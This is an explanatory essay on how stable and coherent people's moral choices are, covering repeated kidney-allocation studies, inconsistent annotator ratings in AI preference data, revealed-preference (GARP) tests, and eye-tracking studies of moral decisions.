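In two studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between two kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the people who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger. The team shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

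In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs had an answer that nearly everyone agreed on, and the other three divided people.

| | Uncontroversial pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the more popular patient | over 99% | 53–72% |
| Average response stability | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |
| Median response time | 5–6 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Mean response time | 7.5–7.8 seconds | 8.8–9.8 seconds |

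Only one pair in the smaller study divided people to the same degree, and its stability was 89.7%. So on controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Stability varied widely between people. On each controversial pair in the larger study, at least 15 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four were less than 60% stable. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

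Allowing for these differences, someone who answered one of the controversial questions on two occasions would contradict themselves roughly one time in five. This is near the top of the range for sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, *How stable are moral judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) found that 8 to 20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not".

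Repeated answers can also show why a group is evenly divided. For one pair of patients, participants chose one 53% of the time and the other 47%. If everyone had been close to indifferent, response stability would have been around 59%. It was 86%, so most of the split came from people with fairly firm but opposite preferences.

### Why a slow answer is a poor warning sign

On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for answers that matched it. Konovalov and Krajbich found a similar difference for choices about money. The difference is too small to identify which individual answers are unstable, meaning that they go against the person's usual choice. Suppose a researcher flags every answer that takes more than 8 seconds, and a third of people's usual answers take longer than that (an invented figure). Out of 100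 answers, about 14 are unstable, and the researcher flags 7 of them along with 29 of the other 86, so four out of five flagged answers match the person's usual choice.

The difference also does not show that a given person slows down when they depart from their usual answer. People who are close to indifferent give most of the unstable answers, and they tend to be slow whichever patient they choose.

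Reading time probably hides much of the difference in how long people take to decide. In the drift-diffusion model with a fixed boundary, someone who is 87% stable takes almost twice as long to decide as someone who is 99% stable. The mean response times for the two kinds of pair were about 9.4 and 7.6 seconds, which would fit the model if people spent roughly four and two seconds deciding, and more than five seconds reading and clicking in both cases.

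Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that haste caused the instability. In the larger study, stability across all six repeated pairs was 93.1%, and it was 92.1% when counting only answers that took at least nine seconds. The number of features to compare didn't explain the instability either, because one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features and people's answers were still 99% stable.

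How close the two patients were by the participant's own standards did predict instability. The team fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to score each patient. On controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients differed more gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The fitted weights depended partly on the repeated answers, which may have inflated this correlation.

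### Do people's weights change too?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of possible pairs, without a correction for chance. The team also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, to see how much agreement to expect from someone perfectly consistent. Models fitted to the simulated sessions agreed on 89% of pairs rather than 100%, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a model exactly.

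The team takes the 9-point gap as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. But the simulated participants' answers had no noise. Someone whose weights never change could also fall below 89% if their answers are noisy, because noise affects which weights fit best.

Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs. Models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. The real gap is probably larger, because the models of the same person used only 60 answers each, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models built from less data are less precise and agree less often.

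*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the study, with eight patient features and up to five sessions about two days apart. It analyses the answers of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

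The team then looked for what predicted a person's stability on each repeated pair.

- **Closeness.** They estimated each person's weights from the questions that weren't repeated, which avoids the circularity in the earlier study. Stability was about 4 percentage points lower for each unit by which the log odds moved towards an even chance.
- **Number of features.** People who spread their weight over more features were less stable. The fitted model puts someone who weighs all eight features equally 24 points below someone who uses only one.
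- **Response time.** Slower answers went with lower stability even after accounting for closeness and the number of features. On a scale from a person's fastest answer to their slowest, the whole range corresponded to 8 points of stability.

The model's predictions of stability were typically off by about 12 points, so response time adds only a little.

### Four patterns of change

Model stability was slightly lower for sessions that were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Keswani and colleagues suspected that this average combined different kinds of people. They split participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which gave four groups.

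| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and changed how much each one counted |

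These groups are approximate. Splitting at the median labels half the sample "less stable" however stable people are. The paper also defines a person's overall model stability as a sum over consecutive sessions, so people who completed fewer sessions may score lower for that reason alone. For the 153 people in the last group, the paper reports a strong upward trend in how far the weights had shifted, but some upward trend was inevitable because the measure is a running total of the shifts and can't decrease.

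People who came to base their choices on only a few features may have learned what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the rest. The choices alone don't show which happened, but the answer affects whether an AI should follow the earlier choices or the later ones.

The choices of less stable people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on some of each person's choices and tested it on others. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

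Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 80% of their answers to it, however well it captures their priorities. For the 153 least stable people, though, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions used for training. This is a better sign of real change, because steady noise would have produced about the same error rate throughout.

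Stable answers may not reflect everything a person believes should count. People who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores differed most from the weights fitted to their choices among people with stable answers, whose choices depended on few features but who reported several others had mattered too. The evidence for this difference between the groups is borderline, and the difference didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

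### Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers treat annotators' ratings as preferences, but some ratings may be non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no view on the question. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

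The team compared pairs of similar items that the same person had scored in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

The 20% PRISM figure is hard to interpret. A check on a much larger set of pairs, using the same standard of similarity, gives 55%. Also, in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure, the two chatbot answers weren't identical, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently.

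Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same answer from the same chatbot, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view on the matter | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
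| Measurement artefact | A misread or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix tasks that people misunderstand, and train on genuine preferences.

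The researchers classified ratings by judging for themselves whether anyone could plausibly hold a view about the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, we can't use the 57% figure to estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

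The three scores for "Hello" are therefore weak evidence of moral values. Someone might put the slider anywhere for a routine greeting and still have a firm view about who should get a kidney. A rating scale also allows a kind of inconsistency that doesn't arise in a choice between two patients, because the annotator has to decide each time what a score of 50 means.

The wording of a request can also affect its score. The team compared each person's scores for three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But annotators scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a difference in meaning.

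### The labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the remaining group is stricter.

This result uses a different definition of consistency. The team sorted requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Other things being equal, an annotator who gives a low score to a worried parent's question about self-harm and a high score to a request for methods counts as less consistent than one who gives both a 90. So the 18.6% doesn't show that verdicts depend on people who contradict themselves.

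Chance may also play a part, since some labels would change between any two panels of only five annotators. The team simulated panels of that size and compared their labels with the verdicts of all annotators. Labels changed for 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

### Chatbot answers judged again after three days

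A more direct test of training data is to ask annotators to repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten of these people came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

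When people had originally called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". We'd expect this if weak preferences are less stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same", which is a smaller change than a reversal.

The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which they describe as approaching the 74% retest rate. A model could score higher than 74%, though, because the retest rate compares two answers that both contain noise. If every comparison were equally uncertain, 74% agreement would mean that each answer matched the person's usual choice about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right about 85% of the time.

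### Telling the explanations apart

A changed answer doesn't reveal its own cause, but different causes should produce different patterns over many questions.

| Explanation | Where answers change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | On questions near the person's indifference point, in no particular order | Estimate weights from other questions and see whether they predict which answers change |
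| Inattention | On easy and hard questions alike | Repeat questions that have an obvious answer |
| Learning or a change of mind | From one session to a later one, and then lastingly | Compare repetitions within a session with repetitions days apart |
| No view | Throughout the topic, whatever the details | Make one option much better and see whether the person switches to it |

The kidney studies best support weak preferences as the explanation for changed answers. Keswani and colleagues used weights inferred from other questions to partly predict which answers would change.

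Random inattention explains little of the instability in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study. People departed from their usual answer on the uncontroversial pairs about 0.7% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will still give their usual answer half the time, so a 0.7% rate implies random clicking on about 1.4% of questions. Random clicking at that rate would account for less than one percentage point of the 13% instability on controversial pairs. This estimate applies only to mostly attentive people, since the team had removed sessions with failed attention checks. Participants may also have read just enough to answer the easy questions, which would look much like a weak preference.

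Response times can help explain why someone's answers change, because people who are careless should answer faster than people who are torn. Among Keswani and colleagues' participants with unstable answers, those whose models were also unstable answered faster than those whose models were stable. Some people in the faster group may have been hurrying.

The evidence for learning is mixed. Prediction errors grew over time for the least stable people, but the time between sessions explained little of the disagreement between models. Both teams repeated pairs within and across sessions, so their data could be used to test the learning explanation directly.

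Having no view is harder to tell apart from being indifferent, because in both cases a person may choose either patient. But if the details change so that one patient would gain ten more years of life, someone who had considered the two equally deserving should now choose that patient, while someone with no view would keep choosing arbitrarily. Nearly all of Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose the same patient when one had a clear advantage, so few can have lacked any view about who should get a kidney.

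### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Engineers could reply that they don't need to know why an answer changed, because they could extend the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how noisy each annotator is, how much each question's wording matters and how often people answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are possible but argue that they don't replace the four categories. One of their reasons is that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient about harm, whereas noise in standard models has no direction. But a richer model could account for this by estimating how lenient each annotator is.

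A model can learn to give little weight to an annotator's erratic ratings without showing whether the annotator was careless, had no view or was torn between two considerations. If a torn annotator chooses one answer 75% of the time, that is useful evidence of a weak preference, and developers may want the AI to reflect it. They have no such reason to preserve the effects of careless reading.

A richer model also needs suitable data, because with only one answer to each question it has to rely on assumptions to separate these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would take much less work than asking everything twice. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

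## Do people's trade-offs fit together across different questions?

A person can answer every repeated question the same way and still have priorities that don't fit together. This can happen, for example, when someone compares three invented kidney patients in pairs and always chooses the one who does better on more of the listed features.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependent children | Years on the waiting list |
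|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 |

This person picks A over B for the extra years and the child, B over C for the extra years and the longer wait, and C over A for the children and the longer wait. Their response stability is 100%, but the choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three patients fits them. Transitivity rules out such cycles by requiring that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The standard choice model gives each patient a single score, so its predictions are always transitive. An analyst could fit it to these answers and get ordinary-looking weights that show no sign of the cycle.

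Because people's choices are noisy, researchers test transitivity using how often a person picks each option. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, by Regenwetter and colleagues, tested the moral preferences of 28 people against two main models. In one, a person has a single ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. In the other, a person has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Everyone's choices were consistent with both models, but a stricter version of the single-ranking model, which allowed little noise, fitted poorly. Nobody had a clear cycle, but this doesn't show that anyone had a firm ranking, because both models are so lenient that someone who tossed a coin on every question would satisfy them.

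### What a divided budget shows

Choosing between two patients shows only which one a person ranks higher. If the person divides a budget instead, their choice shows that they prefer that division to every other one they could have afforded, so a few questions produce many comparisons.

Suppose someone has a budget of 10 for helping people in two groups. In one question, helping a person costs 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, and they choose to help 2 people in the first group and 4 in the second, or (2, 4). In another question the prices are swapped, and they choose (4, 2).

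| Cost per person in each group | Choice | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

At the first prices, (4, 2) would have left 2 unspent, enough to help one more person in the second group. The person choosing could have had (4, 3), but chose (2, 4). If they think helping more people is better, they must rank (2, 4) above (4, 2). At the second prices, the same reasoning shows that they rank (4, 2) above (2, 4), so the two choices contradict each other.

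The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of choices. If a person's choices rank A at least as high as B, directly or through other bundles, the person must never choose B when A costs less than the budget. Under Afriat's theorem, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out, a person's choices satisfy GARP if and only if a single ranking in which more is better could have produced all of them.

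*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that a direct contradiction like the one above is worse than a longer cycle, because the person can't have a settled view about that pair of bundles. In a longer cycle, the person may have a settled view about every pair, even though those views go round in a circle.

The Afriat efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. The analyst shrinks every budget to a fraction *e* of its size, and counts a choice as better than another bundle only if that bundle fits within the smaller budget. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 8, so the comparison counts only if

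$$8 \le 10e,\quad\text{that is,}\quad e \ge 0.8$$

Above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, each rejected bundle costs exactly the smaller budget, so the choices show only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, which is possible if the person ranks them equally. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradiction, so here it is 0.8. Roughly, the person chose as if they were willing to waste a fifth of the budget.

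A person whose choices satisfy GARP has an index of 1. But *Revealed Rationality* warns that a person who violates GARP can also have an index of 1, if a bundle they rejected would have cost exactly their whole budget.

### Giving money to a stranger

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) used this test to check whether people's generosity is coherent. The experimenters gave 176 economics students eight or eleven questions each about dividing tokens with an anonymous student. A token was worth one to four points, depending on the question and who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. For example, a student might divide 60 tokens worth one point each if kept and two points each if passed on. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for each student.

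Eighteen students violated GARP, but 14 of them still had an index of 1, meaning that a tiny change in one choice would have removed the contradiction. Only three scored below a conventional threshold of 0.95, and Andreoni and Miller conclude that over 98% of students chose coherently. The share who passed the strict test was 90%. This figure is fairer to compare with the pass rates of simulated students who divided their tokens at random, which were 22% with eight questions and 5% with eleven.

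Many students passed by following a simple rule. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Choices that follow one of these rules never contradict each other, so all 18 students who failed were among the other 100. That group's 82% pass rate is still far higher than chance would explain.

Varying the value of the tokens also helped to show why people gave. When someone divides a fixed sum, each dollar given helps the other person and narrows the gap between them, so, as *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out, such choices can't separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. Andreoni and Miller could distinguish students who wanted equal payoffs from those who wanted the largest total, because the two aims lead to different divisions when tokens are worth more to one person.

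### Soldiers and civilians

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to choices about sacrificing some people to save others. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that one country is certain to win. That country can keep fighting the enemy's army, or bomb civilians so that the enemy surrenders sooner and fewer soldiers die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them. Participants could usually also choose to sacrifice fewer civilians and save fewer soldiers. Across 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed ranged from 1.17 to 7, and this number served as a price.

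Participants answered all 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once, sacrificing some civilians but not the maximum. This is a problem for the standard choice model, which uses fixed weights. Someone who always valued a civilian at the same number of soldiers would sacrifice as many civilians as possible whenever each death saved enough soldiers, and none otherwise. People who compromise seem to value each further soldier saved less as civilian deaths rise, so they have no single ratio for trading civilians against soldiers.

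These are the results for the baseline version, in which a person could make up to 152 violations:

| | No GARP violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random choices | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: coherent choices with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

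In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The simulated answers, which were copied from participants, varied with price as the group's did on average, but they still contained many contradictions. Something fairly consistent within each real participant must therefore have guided their answers.

The pattern of average answers also made moral sense. When sparing each civilian means losing two soldiers, the formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the averages implies saving about 56% of the soldiers in the baseline version. This rises to 67% if the civilians supported the war and falls to 32% if the soldiers volunteered.

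### Coherence without careful weighing

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system that weighs conflicting values and picks the option that feels most right. In a UC Santa Barbara news article, Guzmán calls this the best explanation when intuitive moral judgments satisfy GARP. But the theorem shows only that people who satisfy GARP choose as if maximizing something. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the same point about shoppers, who can satisfy GARP perfectly without consciously maximizing anything.

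People are coherent if they always refuse to sacrifice any civilians, whatever the numbers, or always sacrifice as many as possible. In the war study, 367 people gave the same extreme answer all 42 times. Guzmán and colleagues recognize that such answers are coherent and rely on the people who compromised, arguing that no inflexible rule can produce coherent compromises.

But always choosing the midpoint is such a rule. If the most civilians anyone could spare is *C* and the most soldiers anyone could save is *S*, the midpoint spares *C*/2 civilians and saves *S*/2 soldiers. This option maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so a single ranking of options by that product explains every choice. A participant could follow this rule by clicking the middle of the list without thinking about what a life is worth. Rounding, and the six scenarios that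 offered only the two extremes, could still cause some violations. Most participants can't have used the rule, because it always saves half the soldiers, whereas the average share of soldiers saved rose as each civilian sacrificed saved more of them. But some may have, and GARP wouldn't distinguish them from people who weighed the deaths carefully.

The midpoint rule also weakens the argument that these judgments must be intuitive. Guzmán and colleagues say that conscious reasoning couldn't keep the answers coherent, because a person would have to remember up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But someone who deliberately follows a simple rule can give coherent answers without remembering any of those comparisons.

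Guzmán and colleagues meant their study partly as a challenge to Greene's dual-process theory. They took one version of it to imply that the emotional objection to killing bystanders can't be traded against other values, which would mean that nobody compromises. Greene replied in a letter that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that this misses their main point, because the theory has no mechanism that would make compromises coherent with one another. They are right that Greene's theory doesn't predict coherent compromises, but coherence alone can't establish their own account, because simpler rules would also produce it.

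Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treat coherence in AI models as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values. A model whose choices fit a ranking may have made them by a process that has nothing to do with morality.

People can also pass because the test is easy. With three options, there are eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise questions, and six of them are transitive, so someone answering at random passes 75% of the time. With seven options and 21 questions, the chance is about 1 in 400. Budget tests also vary in difficulty. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier test with seven budgets that about half of random choosers would have passed. A pass rate therefore means little without the rate for random choosers on the same questions.

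### Incoherence with good reasons

The person who divided the budget of 10 helped more people in whichever group cost more to help. Perhaps they took the high cost as a sign that the group was remote and that nobody else would help it. If so, they had a clear priority, to help neglected people first, and their choices look contradictory only because the researcher recorded how many people they helped in each group but not how neglected each group was.

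In the war study, 78% of participants changed some of their answers when the willingness of the soldiers or civilians changed. Of these participants, 49% had no violations within either version, and 86% had seven or fewer in both. A researcher who combined the two versions without recording who was willing could have concluded that many of these people contradicted themselves, and an AI trained on those records would treat the moral distinction they drew between willing and unwilling people as noise.

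A researcher shouldn't explain away every inconsistency this way, though, because any set of choices becomes coherent if each question can have its own feature. It's better to check whether the added feature predicts answers to new questions. If the person in the example does care about neglect, they should also favour a neglected group that is cheap to help.

GARP also assumes that more is always better, which isn't true for everyone. Andreoni and Miller gave some students fixed divisions of points and let them choose how much each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. A student facing $1 for themselves and $13 for someone else could cut the payoffs to $0.60 and $7.80. Twenty-three per cent were willing to lose money to reduce the other person's payoff, which may be unkind but doesn't mean they were confused.

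A person may also fail the strict test because of a single lapse. In the war simulation, one random slip in 21 answers made 61% of otherwise perfectly coherent choosers fail. So it makes sense to look at how many contradictions a person makes and how large they are, as well as whether they pass.

Even people who pass may be coherent only within one kind of question. According to *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people, people can reverse their judgment of which of two sacrifices is worse when researchers ask differently. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* suggests that real situations may not present trade-offs as explicitly as the war dilemma does.

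### Coherence in groups and averages

AI developers usually combine answers from many people, and a group can be incoherent even when every member is coherent. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three options the same score, as if everyone were indifferent.

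Averaging can also create a ranking that wasn't there. Wasson and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model compared violations of seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, in 12 sets of 21 pairs. The sets varied in how serious the violations were and which one came first. Of the 60 sets of answers, 36 fitted a single ranking by the lenient standard of at least 50% on every pair, far more than chance would produce. Only eight fitted one when the standard was 90%.

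When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had coherent and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. The models answered without reasoning first, and they might be more coherent if they deliberated. Averaging across people can also produce a ranking that no one holds, so a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has a particular set of priorities has to test each person's answers before pooling them.

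## What do eye movements, mouse paths and stated confidence add?

Someone who takes nine seconds to choose between two kidney patients may have spent six of them reading about one patient, or may have gone back and forth between the two. The choice and response time would be the same in both cases. Process measures, such as eye movements and mouse paths, record some of what happens before the answer. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are, let them decline to choose, or interview them about their reasons.

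### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on a screen a person is looking. The analyst draws a box around each option, or each piece of information, and adds up the time the person spends looking at each box. People tend to look more at the option they end up choosing, and *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that their last look before choosing is especially likely to be at that option.

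This could happen because the eyes follow a preference that is already forming, or because looking at something makes people like it more. The attentional drift-diffusion model allows for the second possibility. In the version that Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, describe, evidence moves towards the option in view at an average speed proportional to

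$$V_{\text{in view}}-\theta\,V_{\text{other}}$$

where *V* is an option's value and *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the option that the person isn't looking at. Take *θ* = 0.5. If both options are worth 0.5, the evidence moves at 0.25 towards whichever one the person is looking at. If A is worth 0.8 and B 0.2, it moves towards A at 0.7 while the person looks at A, and still moves towards A, at 0.2, while they look at B. So gaze can tip a close choice, but when one option is clearly better it mostly affects how quickly the person gets there.

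### Interrupting people according to where they look

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to use this link to change people's moral answers. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers side by side, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". After a short time the answers disappeared and participants had to choose one.

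In the first experiment, the computer prompted each participant to choose as soon as they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250. The 20 participants chose the answer they had looked at longer 59.6% of the time. In the second experiment, with 20 new participants, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target and prompted a choice once the participant had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250. Participants chose the target 58.2% of the time, and none reported noticing that their eyes controlled the timing.

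Some people never looked at the target for long enough. After three seconds the computer asked them anyway, and the team left these time-outs out of its main analysis. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) objected that this could produce the whole effect, an argument that Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, explain in detail. Imagine 200 trials on which people have already made up their minds, 100 for the target and 100 against it, and the timing changes nothing. People look longer at the answer they favour, so they might meet the 750-millisecond rule on 95 of the first hundred trials but only 65 of the second. Without the time-outs, the target wins 95 of the remaining 160 trials, or 59%, although it won exactly half of the original 200. (These numbers are invented.)

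When Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version and included the time-outs, the effect on moral answers disappeared. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported a smaller but still statistically significant effect when they included theirs. Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions about the questions, so they gave 56 students 36 moral questions that had split a pilot sample roughly evenly.

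| Experiment | Time-outs | Target chosen, time-outs left out | Target chosen, time-outs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, second experiment | 15.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, third experiment | 9.9% | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral questions | 23.6% | 62.7% | 52.3% |

Leaving out the time-outs therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent effect in two of these experiments, and for about two fifths of it in Pärnamets and colleagues' third experiment. The remaining effect in Falandays and Spivey's data is that people were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it was the target than when the other answer was. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Falandays and Spivey allowed for differences between people and between questions, although they think their sample may have been too small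 to detect it.

Even if the effect is real, it also wouldn't show that looking changes moral preferences. Pärnamets and colleagues conclude that gaze influences moral decisions as well as reflecting them, but they controlled only when the prompt appeared, not where people looked. If people waver and their eyes simply follow whichever option they currently favour, a prompt that appears while they are looking at the target will still tend to catch them leaning towards it.

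*The Power of Attention* (Ghaffari and Fiedler, 2018) came closer to testing whether looking itself affects choice. Its first study, with 116 people, used the same kind of interruption and had the same selection problem. In the second, with 100 people, the answers appeared and disappeared on the screen to match how an earlier participant had looked at them. If looking builds a preference, people who see that pattern should tend to make the earlier participant's choice. Falandays and colleagues report that people made that choice on 53% of moral questions, and that the pattern had no effect on questions about helping others, such as whether to carry a stranger's groceries. Ghaffari and Fiedler conclude that decisions depend mostly on people's own thinking and only slightly on what happens to be in view.

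### From options to values

A person's gaze at the options shows which one they are leaning towards, but their choice will soon show that anyway. To learn which value they are considering, a researcher has to display each consideration in a separate place on the screen.

In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (Teoh, Yao and colleagues, 2020), sixty people accepted or rejected proposed payments to themselves and an anonymous partner. Each proposal gave one of the two more than $50 and the other less. If the proposal was rejected, both got $50. The two amounts appeared in separate places, and people had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to decide.

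Teoh and colleagues found that people given only 1.5 seconds to choose looked disproportionately at their own payment for roughly the first 0.3 seconds. People given 10 seconds showed no reliable bias. The more someone looked at their own payment early on, the less generous they were, and early gaze explained about 11% of the variation in generosity. People also made generous choices slightly less often under time pressure (37% against 41%), but this difference didn't appear in two repetitions of the experiment. As an alternative to dual-process theory, the researchers propose that a hurried person may act selfishly because they haven't yet looked at the other person's payment, without having any selfish intuition.

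Attention can also distort the exchange rates that researchers want to measure. The person from earlier has weights of 0.10 per life year and 0.5 per child, so one child offsets five years. Suppose that a feature counts for only 30% of its weight while they aren't looking at it. If they divide their time equally between the two features, both weights shrink by the same proportion and the exchange rate stays at five. If they spend 70% of the time on the child, the average weight on a child is 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.395, and the average weight on a year is 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.051, so one child seems to offset 7.7 years.

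If a large photograph of the child drew the person's gaze, the analyst should correct for this. But the person may have looked at the child because children matter to them, and the correction would then remove part of that priority. Teoh and colleagues recognize that gaze can both influence choices and reflect preferences. They fitted a drift-diffusion model that used each person's moment-to-moment gaze and estimated separate weights for the person's own payment, the partner's payment and fairness. In the model, people's preferences predicted where they looked first. The team also made people look at the partner's payment instead of their own, which increased generosity, but only under time pressure. With enough time, people presumably take in both amounts, whichever they see first.

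It is risky to treat a long look as a sign of value. *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* reports that participants in a virtual-reality trolley problem looked slightly longer towards the person they sacrificed than towards the one they saved. The difference was about 7% overall, which could be chance, and 21% when the two people differed in gender. If looking meant valuing, these participants would have cared more about the person they sacrificed. Pleskac (2023) adds that where people look is not the same as what they attend to. Gaze also depends on layout and perhaps on reading habits. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports that people became more cooperative in a simple two-player game when the experimenters changed how the options appeared, and it recommends repeating the test with people who read from right to left.

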